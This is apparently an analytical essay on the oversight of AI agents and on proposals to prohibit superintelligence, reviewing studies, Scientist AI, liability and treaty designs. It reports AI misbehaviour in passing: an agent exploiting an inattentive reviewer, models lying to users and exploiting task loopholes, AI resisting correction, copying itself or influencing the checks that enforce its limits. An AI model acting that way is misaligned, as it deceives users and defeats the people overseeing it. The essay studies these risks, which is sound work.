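Making a task ten times as long cancels the benefit of a reviewer who stops 90% of errors. The benefit also shrinks if the reviewer tires. If she stops 90% of errors for the first 20 steps but only half after that, the chance of a harmful error in 100 steps is about 34%, not much lower than if she had stopped only half from the start.

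Real errors often depend on each other. If an agent misreads the dates of a trip, it may book the flight, hotel and car hire for the wrong days. One good check of the dates would prevent several errors, but a reviewer who also misread them could approve every step.

### What happens when people check an agent's work

Automation bias and approval fatigue can lead human reviewers to let a larger share of errors through. Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output too much, even when other evidence contradicts it. Approval fatigue is the loss of care that can set in after repeated requests for approval, as when people click "accept" on one website notice after another.

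*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 participants, of people checking an agent that uses a web browser. In the first, people supervised the agent on several errands at once and could edit its plan, take over the browser and approve irreversible actions. Excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical faults, the person and the agent together still got the wrong result in 1 of 9 attempts to order a pizza, 5 of 10 to list tuna recipes, and 10 of 12 to work out the savings from annual aquarium passes.

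The failed pizza order looks like automation bias. The agent logged that it had added three items to the basket, and the participant believed the log even though the browser showed only two.

In the second study, participants used three kinds of summary to judge answers the agent had already produced. They found the most errors with a summary built around the task's specification and the fewest with a flowchart of the agent's process. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had followed a reasonable process. A sensible plan can therefore hide a mistake in carrying it out.

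The third study tested a new display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants who used it found errors faster, by about 0.65 standard deviations, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right, by about 0.85 standard deviations. A company that measured only speed and user satisfaction might conclude that the display had made its agent safer.

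These studies are too small to show what share of errors reviewers generally stop. The participants in the first study all worked for a large technology company and already knew about agents. The errands were also harmless, and people might take more care over a medical decision. Nobody had to approve hundreds of requests in a row, so the studies provide little evidence about approval fatigue. But eight of the 12 participants in the first study wanted to leave the agent running while they did something else, and one said it was hard to go back after missing the point where a check was needed.

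The wider evidence on whether human involvement improves results is mixed. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite studies in which agents with human help did better than agents working alone, but also a review of 106 experiments in which people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. This matters for any rule that counts a click as human control. Feng and colleagues observe that an agent that needs only a simple approval to complete a risky task is about as risky as one that needs no approval. They also warn that an agent whose aims conflict with its user's could take advantage of a user who has stopped paying attention.

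### Scientist AI

If people cannot check agents well, they could instead build AI that is not an agent. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has proposed a modern form of tool AI that he calls Scientist AI. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues divide agency into intelligence, goals, and "affordances" (the actions open to a system). They argue that a dangerous loss of control requires all three. Scientist AI would have intelligence but no goals, and it could do almost nothing except state probabilities.

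It would work in two stages. A "world model" produces many theories that could explain the data and weights each one by how well it predicts the data and how short it is. In the standard version of this method, every extra bit needed to write a theory down halves its starting weight. A theory that is 10 bits longer than another therefore starts with about a thousandth of the weight, and has to give the data about a thousand times higher probability to end up with the same weight.

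An "inference machine" then answers questions by taking a weighted average of the theories' predictions. Suppose two theories about a new drug remain, with weights of 70% and 30%. The risk of serious harm is 1% under the first theory and 40% under the second. The weighted average is 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 40%, or 12.7%. A system that adopted the more likely theory would report a risk of only 1%.

Bengio and colleagues want to use such a system for scientific research, for research on how to build superintelligence safely, and as a guardrail for agents. The guardrail would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action causes harm, and block the action if the estimate was above a limit that people had set. Unlike a human reviewer, it would not become less careful after many requests. The design is also meant to distinguish what people have written from what is true, since a system that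 only imitates human writing will also imitate people's lies and mistakes.

The most serious objection, which Bengio and colleagues raise themselves, is that a user could turn the system into an agent by repeatedly asking which action an agent would take to reach some goal, taking that action and reporting the result. A short program could automate this. Bengio and colleagues would have a second copy of the system refuse dangerous questions, but this fails if someone steals the model and runs it without the second copy. They accept that technical measures are not enough and also call for security and legislation. The design therefore protects better against accidents than against people who want an agent.

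A system's answers can also change the world even if the system has no goals. If a trusted system predicted that a bank would probably fail, customers might withdraw their money and make it fail, while a prediction that the bank was safe might persuade them to leave their money there and so also come true. Bengio and colleagues suggest asking for predictions about an imagined world in which the system does not exist or has no influence. That removes the problem of self-fulfilling answers, but the predictions may be less useful to the customers, who live in a world where everybody has heard them.

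Nobody has shown that the method works at the necessary scale. Researchers had tried these techniques only on theories in particular fields that were short enough for a neural network much smaller than the leading ones to generate. Bengio and colleagues expect more computing power to bring the system closer to the correct probabilities, but they can guarantee this only in the limit of infinite computing power. They also say that a guardrail must be at least as capable as the agent it guards. Scientist AI would therefore have to keep up with the most advanced agents, whose developers have far more money.

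Bengio and colleagues think people might safely operate autonomous agents with narrow abilities, such as those that drive cars, if the agents' limits make a loss of control unlikely enough.

### Aguirre and the meeting of three properties

The physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, bases a proposed law on a similar distinction. Aguirre (2025) argues in *Keep the Future Human* that AI is most dangerous when it combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He defines full AGI as a system with all three that can do essentially every human cognitive task on its own, at or above the level of top experts. Hendrycks and colleagues use a much lower standard, that of a well-educated adult.

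A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow. A modest personal assistant may be autonomous and general but not very intelligent. A system that answers difficult questions on any subject may be general and intelligent but passive. Aguirre thinks people can manage all of these. He expects a system that is autonomous, general and intelligent to be able to replace people altogether, and to take power from its owners instead of giving them more. He argues that nobody can control something they can neither understand nor predict.

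His main legal tool is liability. Normally, someone who sues a company has to show that it was at fault. For systems that combine the three properties, Aguirre wants strict liability, under which developers pay for harm even if they took all reasonable care. The law already treats owners of explosives and wild animals this way. The liability would also be "joint and several", so a victim could sue any company that helped produce the system. In some cases, executives would face criminal charges. A developer could return to ordinary liability by showing that its system was weak, narrow or passive, or had sufficient guarantees of safety and control.

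This would give companies a reason to leave out one of the three properties, and it could start before regulators agreed on detailed standards. But fear of lawsuits will not deter developers who think a catastrophe is very unlikely. Aguirre accepts that liability is not the right way to prevent large-scale risks in the long run. He also wants licences, and hard limits on the computing power that developers use to train and run AI.

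Aguirre proposed an initial limit of 10^27 arithmetic operations for training, more than anyone had used for a single system when he wrote. Companies would have to report any training above 10^25 operations. Such limits can become less effective as programmers find more efficient methods. Aguirre cites a study of image recognition in which the computing power needed for a given performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the same were true of the most capable systems, an ability that first took 10^27 operations would need only about 10^25 after five years, well below the limit. In that case, Aguirre says, a computing limit would not be useful for very long.

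The boundaries of the three properties are also uncertain. Aguirre admits that it is difficult to draw hard lines around AGI, and courts would have to decide how much generality is too much. The exemption for passive systems has the same weakness as Scientist AI, because a customer could connect a passive system to a program that acts on its answers. Joint and several liability would help if the original developer remained responsible, but then the developer of a passive system could not rely on the exemption.

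Aguirre's test would not cover the AI travel agent that buys tickets without asking, because that agent is neither very general nor very intelligent. His proposal is meant to prevent catastrophe and the replacement of people, while Mitchell and colleagues also want to prevent ordinary harms such as lost money and leaked messages.

### Lost benefits, competition and bounded delegation

Researchers have identified several drawbacks to a rule against full autonomy. Mitchell and colleagues mention the view that strong AI could make up for human error and irrationality. Feng and colleagues think most fully autonomous agents may not be worth the risk, but they describe cases in which a person makes the result worse, for example because she can't understand complicated information. They also think careful development of such agents may be justified in a closed environment, such as a simulation,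 where mistakes cannot affect anyone outside.

The reviewer calculation shows how this could happen if the person who stops 90% of the agent's errors also spoils some correct steps. If she turns one correct step in 200 into a harmful one, the chance of at least one harmful error in 100 steps rises from about 10% to about 45%. If she spoils about one in 110, the risk is the same as it would be without her. This is a strong objection to letting an unqualified person rewrite an agent's work, but a weaker one to giving her a veto, because refusing to buy a plane ticket usually does less harm than buying the wrong one.

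Human approval also takes time. If each approval takes 30 seconds, 100 of them take 50 minutes, and a person might book the trip faster alone. Such delays add to the commercial pressure for autonomy that Gwern Branwen described in 2016. Bengio and colleagues argue that competition between companies and between countries favours more autonomous systems, even if everyone would be safer with less autonomous ones. They think global coordination is the only solution, and hope that a safer way to get most of the benefits would make agreement easier.

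Mitchell responds to worries about progress by arguing that developers should innovate in a different direction. In an interview for the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Coming Age of Agentic AI*, she said that the greatest need was for new work on guardrails, security and privacy. This is a fair answer to the worry that limits would leave engineers with nothing to invent, but it does not help a company whose rival skips the guardrails and sells its agent first.

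Bounded delegation, in which a person sets limits in advance and the agent acts alone within them, may work better than either full autonomy or constant approval. A traveller might let an agent spend up to £600 on refundable tickets and require it to ask about anything else. She can then consider a few decisions carefully instead of approving every search. If only five of 100 steps can do lasting harm, checking those five takes two and a half minutes. At the same 1% error rate, the chance of a harmful error in those steps is about 5% without a reviewer and 0.5% with one who stops 90% of errors.

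Feng and colleagues propose "autonomy certificates" for AI agents. A developer would give an independent body a working agent and evidence that the agent stays at or below a stated level of autonomy. The body would test the agent before issuing a certificate for particular tools and a particular setting. A developer that gave the agent a new tool would have to renew the certificate.

The test that Feng and colleagues suggest has a flaw. Evaluators would first let the agent work alone, then add human help until it succeeded, and set its level by the least help it needed. This measures what the agent can do without people, but the paper defines autonomy as how much the agent's designers let it do. A very capable agent that always asks before paying might receive the highest level because it could have finished without asking. Evaluators certifying an agent for bounded delegation should instead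 test whether it stops when it reaches a limit.

Bounded delegation also depends on choosing the right limits. Feng and colleagues note that it may be hard to tell which actions are consequential enough to need approval, and Mitchell and colleagues warn that a series of safe-looking steps may combine to cause harm. A traveller can foresee most of the ways a booking might go wrong, but someone setting limits for an agent far more intelligent than herself has to foresee plans she could not have thought of.

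## 2025 to 2026: the call to prohibit superintelligence

Campaigners for a prohibition think that nobody can yet set adequate limits for an agent far more intelligent than people, so nobody should build one. Their campaign grew out of an open letter that the Future of Life Institute published in March 2023. The institute asked AI laboratories to stop, for at least six months, training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had just released. More than 33,700 people signed the letter, according to *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*, but no leading laboratory stopped. Elon Musk, who signed it, launched his own AI company within months.

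Later that year, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, but it asked for no particular policy. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), which Andrea Miotti drafted with a colleague, would have banned AI systems above a set amount of computing power. It borrowed from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. Miotti founded ControlAI, a nonprofit that now campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

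### The Statement on Superintelligence

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Institute launched on 22 October 2025, sets two conditions for lifting its prohibition instead of a six-month limit. There must be "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and there must be "strong public buy-in". The wording makes both conditions necessary but not sufficient, so a government could keep the prohibition even after both were met. The statement doesn't specify how many scientists make a consensus, or whether the public in one country can consent on behalf of everyone else.

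More than 800 public figures had signed the call by its launch, according to Engadget's *Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and 800 others want a ban*. The press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), lists the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio alongside Steve Bannon, a former aide to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. A retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff and an adviser to the Pope on AI also signed. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* soon reported more than 50,000 signatures. By July 2026 the Future of Life Institute counted 71,390, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō.

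The list of signatories shows that opposition to superintelligence crosses party lines. It is weaker evidence about whether engineers could control such a system, since few signatories have expertise in that. They may also have signed for different reasons, because the preamble mentions unemployment, lost freedoms and national security as well as extinction.

Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, signed the call and said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". In his view, it only asks developers to take proper precautions with a technology that they themselves say has a substantial chance of wiping out humanity.

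Russell has a point. A moratorium usually lasts for a fixed time, and a ban usually has no conditions for lifting it. People don't usually say that governments ban new medicines, even though a company may not sell one until regulators accept that it is safe. But a drug company knows which trials to run and which agency will judge them, whereas the *Statement* doesn't specify what tests a superintelligence must pass or who would judge the results. The condition about public support is also separate from safety, so the prohibition would remain if engineers proved that a superintelligence was perfectly controllable but most people still did not want it. In practice, it would be a ban for a company that wants to start building today.

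### What the poll found

The Institute released a poll with the *Statement*. For *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 American adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. Respondents read a description of "superhuman AI" as systems that significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks. They also read that supporters expected enormous benefits, that critics warned of extreme risks, and that many researchers thought such systems could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks.

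When asked how superhuman AI should be developed, 64% of adults chose one of two cautious answers. About 34% wanted developers to wait until they had confirmed that it was safe and controllable, and 30% said that nobody should ever develop it. The press release describes the whole 64% as wanting to wait for scientific agreement on safety, although only about a third of adults supported the *Statement*'s conditional position. The Institute's longer summary, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (Future of Life Institute, 2025), mentions both answers.

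Max Tegmark, the Institute's president, said that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". This is true in the sense that only 5% wanted companies to develop it as quickly as possible, but the 95% includes roughly 11% who chose development through normal business processes.

On another question, 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, and 64% supported an immediate pause until developers prove it safe. Those figures add up to 137%, so at least 37% of respondents supported both. A person can consistently want a pause followed by slow development, but some respondents may have agreed with anything that sounded careful. The poll is good evidence that Americans are wary of superintelligence, but much weaker evidence that they support any particular law. Their wariness does not seem to come from ignorance, since 72% of the respondents who knew most about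 what AI can already do gave one of the two cautious answers, compared with 49% of those who knew least.

### A precautionary argument in four premises

The *Statement* lists dangers but does not argue from them to a prohibition. Its supporters' reasoning is a precautionary argument, with four premises:

1. Nobody can show that a superintelligent system would stay under human control.
2. If control failed, the harm could be irreversible.
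3. Narrower AI can supply most of the benefits.
4. Anyone who wants to build the system has to show that it is safe, and critics do not have to show that it is dangerous.

It follows that nobody should build a superintelligence until somebody can show that it would stay under control.

### Can anyone show that it would stay under control?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligence made with anything like current methods would kill everyone. They start from the claim that developers "grow" AI systems rather than craft them, which Soares also discusses in Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025). Engineers write a procedure that adjusts billions of numbers until the system's answers score well, but nobody fully understands how those numbers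 produce the answers. So developers can reward good behaviour, but they cannot write a goal into the system and check that it is there.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare training with evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who passed on their genes, and a taste for sugar helped them survive, but their descendants invented calorie-free sweeteners and contraception. Similarly, an AI might acquire goals that match its developers' wishes during training but diverge from them once it has more options. Because of instrumental convergence, an AI with almost any such goal would have a reason to resist correction.

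The comparison is imperfect because developers, unlike evolution, can examine what they produce and retrain it when it starts to go wrong. But they have not managed this reliably so far. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, point out that users can still trick leading models into giving forbidden answers, and that models exploit loopholes in their tasks and lie to users despite their developers' best efforts. These failures support the claim that nobody can show a superintelligence would stay under control. The precautionary argument needs only that claim, not the stronger one that everyone would die, which these failures do not establish.

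The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that full control is impossible even in principle. He imagines a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. If the car takes orders literally, it brakes in the middle of the motorway. If it interprets them sensibly, it pulls over at the first safe place. A car that tries to serve her wishes might guess that she needs a toilet and drive to a rest stop. A car with complete authority would not wait for an order, and might take her to the gym because exercise would be good for her. As the car uses more of its own judgement, it makes fewer stupid mistakes, but the passenger has less control.

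Yampolskiy also describes a paradox in which someone orders a perfectly obedient machine to disobey. The machine cannot comply, because obeying the order would mean disobeying it. This proves that no machine can follow every order a person could put into words, but safety requires only that people can stop the machine and keep it from certain actions.

His argument from unpredictability is more troubling. To predict everything a superintelligence would do, people would have to be as intelligent as it is. Yet people can sometimes predict what a system will not do. A beginner cannot foresee a chess program's next move but knows it will be legal, because separate software rejects illegal moves. Such a limit works only while the system cannot influence what enforces it, and judging by Vinge's prisoner, that would be hard to guarantee.

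Yampolskiy's argument supports prohibiting superintelligence. But if he is right, scientists could never honestly reach the consensus that the *Statement* requires for lifting the prohibition, which would therefore be permanent.

Some AI companies hope that AI systems will do much of the work on alignment, the problem of getting AI to pursue the goals people intend. Scher and colleagues doubt this plan because the early systems would already have to be trustworthy, or people would have to get useful work out of systems they did not trust. Systems capable enough to solve alignment might also be capable enough to be dangerous. Good's plan to ask a docile machine how to control it had the same difficulty.

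### Would failure be irreversible?

Lord Browne, a former British defence secretary, compares superintelligence with nuclear weapons in *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, published by RUSI, a British defence think tank. A bomb cannot improve itself, copy itself or resist being shut down, and he expects a superintelligence to be able to do all three. He also recalls that before the first atomic test in 1945, some scientists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They calculated that this was extraordinarily unlikely, and went ahead. Browne argues that nobody can offer similar reassurance about superintelligence.

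The scientists in 1945 could make their calculation because they had a theory of nuclear reactions. There is no comparable theory of what a superintelligence would do, so people rely on expert opinion. Scher and colleagues call the chance of extinction unacceptable, saying that many experts put it at around 10%. They cite a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, in which 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform people at every task. Most respondents gave a lower figure. None of the respondents had past superintelligences on which to base their estimates.

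But the premise is only that failure could be irreversible, which is hard to deny. People might recover if the system ran in one data centre and they noticed the failure in time. They could not recover if it had copied itself to thousands of machines or killed everyone. Such harm would be irreversible even if it were unlikely, though a low probability weakens the case for a prohibition.

### Can narrower AI supply most of the benefits?

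In Hardin's press release, the historian Yuval Noah Harari calls superintelligence "completely unnecessary" and suggests building controllable tools instead. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, is a good example of such a tool. It does one job, and two of its makers shared a Nobel Prize for it in 2024. But it learned from well over 100,000 protein structures that laboratories had already worked out, and researchers could measure exactly how close each prediction was. Researchers trying to cure ageing have no comparable set of solved cases to train a system on.

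Narrow tools may therefore do well where there is plenty of data and a clear measure of success. Whether a collection of them could deliver most of what a superintelligence might discover is unknown, and people who want a cure for ageing have reason to doubt it. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would sacrifice some beneficial capabilities. A supporter could give up the claim that narrow tools would deliver most of the benefits, but would then have to argue that the danger outweighs the benefits lost, which transhumanists who want superintelligence dispute.

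### Who has to prove what?

There are good reasons to place the burden of proof on companies building superintelligence. They choose to create the risk, expect to profit, and know more about the system than anyone else, while billions of people share the danger without having agreed to it. In the Future of Life Institute podcast interview *The Case for a Global Ban on Superintelligence*, Miotti discusses comparisons with tobacco regulation. Cigarette companies sold their products for decades while researchers gathered evidence of harm, much of it from people who had already fallen ill. Critics of superintelligence could not gather evidence that way if the first serious failure killed everyone.

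A burden of proof is only fair, though, if some evidence could meet it. Scher and colleagues suggest that it might be enough to have an alignment field with a years-long record of solving problems, established agreement that its methods would work on a superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious development project under global monitoring. That record would have to come from weaker systems. If critics insist that nothing learned from weaker systems could apply to a superintelligence, they are in effect asking for a permanent ban, because no evidence would satisfy them.

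### Three designs for a prohibition

The *Statement* leaves the details to governments. Scher and colleagues, who work at MIRI, have drafted an international agreement. Another version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appears on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, with a warning that its writers are neither policymakers nor well versed in international law. ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* starts with national laws, and the group's longer proposal, *A Narrow Path*, adds international institutions.

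| | The *Statement* | Scher and colleagues | ControlAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is forbidden | Developing superintelligence | Superintelligence, large training runs, and research that makes AI more capable | Deliberately developing superintelligence, and precursors such as automated AI research and hacking |
| How to measure it | Performance on cognitive tasks | Arithmetic operations used in training | What a system can do |
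| Who verifies | Not specified | An international technical body, with separate American and Chinese checks | Companies show that a system will not use forbidden abilities, within a licensing system |
| A state that refuses | Not specified | Loses access to AI chips and may face sanctions, then sabotage or military strikes | International institutions would guard against rogue development |

The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues is by far the strictest. It would forbid any new training run above 10^24 operations, a thousandth of Aguirre's proposed limit. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and smaller runs would need no permission. The agreement would allow exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medical technology.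 People could keep using existing models, but companies could not build better general ones.

To stop secret training, the agreement would require anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to keep it in a monitored facility. Each chip can do just under 10^15 operations a second. A small group running 16 chips at half their maximum speed, which is realistic, could break the reporting rule at 10^22 operations in about two weeks, but would need about four years to break the main limit of 10^24.

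The United States and China would form the first Executive Council, which makes decisions by consensus. The Council must approve each surprise inspection, and the articles on the Council and on inspections make no exception for a member under suspicion. Either country could therefore block a surprise inspection of its own sites. The other would then have to rely on its own intelligence services, whistleblowers, and the inspectors already at declared sites. Scher and colleagues expect both countries to want independent verification anyway, but a veto would leave them least certain in the most important cases.

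The provisions for states that refuse to join are harsher than those in most arms treaties. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) explains that members would not have to enforce the prohibition on outsiders themselves, but they would have to assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures against them. If export controls and sanctions failed, a member with credible evidence of a forbidden project could sabotage it, seize its chips or bomb the data centre. The attacker would have to publish its reasons, stop once the threat had gone, and take no territory. Other members would agree not to treat the attack as aggression.

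Scher and colleagues cite the American and Israeli strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent, and they do show that states will sometimes use force to stop a weapons programme. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. A threat of such strikes would be much less credible against Russia, and bombing a data centre there could start the kind of war the agreement is meant to help prevent.

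ControlAI's approach would restrict systems based on what they can do, so it would cover a dangerous system that took very little computing power to train, which a limit on training operations would miss. However, nobody can reliably predict a system's abilities before training it, so regulators might discover a forbidden ability only after the system existed and somebody could steal it. The boundaries are also unclear, since an assistant that writes code for AI researchers already automates part of their work. A law could combine both methods by setting a limit on operations before training and testing the system's abilities afterwards. *A Narrow Path* aims to prevent superintelligence for 20 years, whereas Scher and colleagues would continue their halt for as long as the danger lasts, potentially for decades.

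In a blog post also called *A narrow path*, the futurist David Wood distinguishes four choices: being careful with superintelligence, restricting it, pausing it, and pausing all new improvements in AI platforms. He sees strong arguments against each. The *Statement* calls for a pause on superintelligence, and the agreement from Scher and colleagues comes close to a pause on all new general AI. Signing the *Statement* is therefore not an endorsement of the agreement, though Scher and colleagues present the agreement as a way to put the *Statement* into practice.

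### "It doesn't exist, and the law can't define it"

In *What do we want from AI?*, Robert Fisher, an AI researcher at the University of Edinburgh, describes *Terminator*-style killer AI agents as "100 years from now" science fiction that may or may not prove possible. He expects AI to be largely a useful tool that helps people do things 10% better, and he would rather discuss the good uses people want from it.

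Nobody has built a superintelligence, but recent progress makes it seem unwise to assume that doing so will take a century. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimates the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The figure was about three and a half minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023. In 2026 METR put it at 16 hours or more for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which is near the limit of what its tasks can measure. Success at such tasks is not superintelligence, and progress might slow. Scher and colleagues cite independent forecasters whose median dates for AI that can automate AI research range from 2028 to 2033. A government cannot safely plan around the latest forecast when experts disagree by decades.

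Supporters can also reply that banning something that does not exist does little harm. The Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons, which prohibits lasers designed to cause permanent blindness, is a precedent for acting early. This reply works for the *Statement*, because a ban on superintelligence does no harm while nobody can build one, but it fails for the agreement from Scher and colleagues, which would stop companies from training models like those already on sale. They argue for acting now because nobody can tell in advance which training run will produce a dangerous system, and because chips will become harder to track as they spread. That case depends on superintelligence being fairly close, since a limit of 10^24 operations would be a very burdensome precaution if it were a century away.

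The objection about definitions is partly right. The Institute's threshold of "essentially all cognitive tasks" would be difficult to apply in court. A company could point to a few tasks its system did badly, such as judging wine or comforting a child, and nobody has decided how many such exceptions the threshold allows. Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, a capability that no inspector could safely test. "AI" is also hard to define. Fisher's definition is broad enough to include following written rules, which he traces back to a Sumerian legal code of about 2100 BC. Scher and colleagues admit that their definition may be too broad and needs refining to clearly exclude spellcheckers.

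When a danger is hard to define, lawmakers regulate something easier to measure. They can set a speed limit without defining dangerous driving. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, without having to agree on which weapons were too destructive. Scher and colleagues propose a limit on AI training operations, and their agreement would treat any unauthorised training above it as an attempt to build superintelligence. Such a law is possible to write, but it will forbid some harmless systems and may miss some dangerous ones, which is a reason to revise the limit regularly.

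### "Nobody could enforce it, and rivals would carry on"

Fisher understands why people propose a ban, but he thinks economic competition and national defence make any delay unlikely. The failure of the 2023 letter supports him, but that letter relied on voluntary restraint, so its failure is weaker evidence against a law with inspectors.

Advances in AI currently require thousands of expensive, specialised chips that only a few companies can make. An essay in the online magazine Persuasion argues that this industrial scale makes monitoring possible. Joy's small laboratories lacked that scale. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre describes chips that run only a licensed amount of computation before they need fresh permission, so a regulator could switch off a system by withholding that permission. But Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, acknowledges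 that inspectors may find it hard to tell harmless AI work from dangerous work, even when they know where the chips are.

Gains in efficiency are a more serious problem, as they are for Aguirre's limit. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to train a language model to a given level falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^24 operations to train today would take 10^22 in a little over four years. The 16 unmonitored chips could then finish in two weeks a training run that would take them four years today. Progress can also come suddenly. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, saved about two years of ordinary progress. The *Persuasion* essay warns that monitoring could become impossible within a few years. Enforcement therefore looks feasible now, but would become steadily less so unless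 the prohibition also covered research into efficiency.

The worry about rivals is strongest when a country acts alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States stopped, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Browne wants Britain to prohibit superintelligence at home and then build a coalition, and the *Persuasion* essay recommends the same order for the United States. A ban without a treaty would be riskier for the United States than for Britain, which is not leading the race and so might set an example while giving up little.

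In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, Miotti (2026) argues that a treaty is possible because no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity, and Browne agrees. The argument holds only if leaders believe that they could not control the system, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose two countries each value winning the race at 100, a treaty that both obey at 60, losing the race at 10, and catastrophe at zero. Suppose also that whoever builds a superintelligence keeps it under control with probability p, and that the two countries are equally likely to win if both race.

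- **If the rival obeys the treaty:** Racing is worth 100p and obeying is worth 60, so a country does better to obey if p is below 0.6.
- **If the rival races:** Racing is worth 55p and holding back is worth 10p, so a country does better to race whatever the value of p, unless it is zero.

The treaty is therefore stable if leaders think that whoever builds a superintelligence would probably lose control of it, and if they can see that the rival is complying. If they can't see whether the rival is complying, or if their own engineers persuade them that control is 90% likely, they have a reason to race. So supporters have to convince the leaders of both countries that control is unlikely, as well as provide verification. Scher and colleagues concede that in 2025 neither government was worried enough to agree to a halt.

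### Would enforcement concentrate power?

Max More warned in 2000 that relinquishment would need oppressive enforcement. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement creates some opportunities for authoritarian abuse, but they argue that the present course is worse. If a company built a superintelligence that it could control, one to ten people might command the most powerful technology in history, with little to stop them from keeping that power permanently.

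This is a fair answer to anyone who wants the race to continue because they distrust governments, but it compares the agreement with the most dangerous alternative. A government could instead require licences, public audits and limits on how much power one company may hold, without giving two countries a veto over large training runs everywhere. States outside the agreement would lose access to advanced AI chips, and most member states would have no vote on the Executive Council. An Indian or Brazilian government might reasonably see the agreement as a way for the United States and China to control AI.

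The research rules would intrude on private life much more than the chip rules, since few people own half a million dollars' worth of chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers and that around 70,000 people attend the leading conferences. Officials might interview people who have worked on restricted topics, keep track of their jobs, and place American and Chinese auditors inside some organisations. Governments would punish forbidden research, and Scher and colleagues suggest states might consider treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity. An authoritarian government could easily use the same powers against a programmer it disliked for other reasons.

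Scher and colleagues propose narrow legal powers, international oversight and openness about how officials use those powers. They dislike restricting research, but they argue that limits on chips alone would eventually fail as training became more efficient, and that governments would then have to monitor ordinary home computers to keep the prohibition working. Anyone who supports a prohibition lasting more than a few years therefore has to defend supervising researchers.

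## 2025 to 2026: transhumanist arguments that superintelligence is worth the risk

Some transhumanists oppose a prohibition on superintelligence because, if it lasted for decades, many people alive when it began would die before it ended. They argue that everyone now alive will die unless medicine makes radical progress, and that a superintelligence might make that progress in time. Others, like Hugo de Garis's Cosmists, argue that artificial minds would be worthy successors to humanity. Transhumanists who oppose building AGI, such as Zoltan Istvan, have to answer both arguments.

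### Why Bostrom put safety before speed

Nick Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) contains the best-known calculation of the loss from delay. Bostrom assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains about 10^13 stars and that each could support 10 billion people. If each person lives for about a century, every second of delay in settling those stars loses more than 10 trillion potential lives.

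Bostrom concluded from this that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than speed, although the argument seems to favor haste. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses only a tiny fraction of the possible lives, while extinction loses all of them. He estimated that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years (1% of a billion years).

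The conclusion depends on counting people who might never exist. On a "person-affecting" view, extinction is bad only because it harms people who exist now or will exist anyway. Bostrom thought that utilitarians who hold this view would have to balance safety against speed, because a cure for ageing that arrives in 200 years saves nobody alive today.

He worked out that balance 23 years later. Most of the difference in the result comes from whose interests he counts, though Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* (2026) describes it as a striking evolution in his thinking. He told critics online that he would not claim the person-affecting view is correct, and that he had left an analysis that includes future generations for later work.

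### Surgery for a fatal condition

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette, since about 170,000 people die every day without superintelligence.

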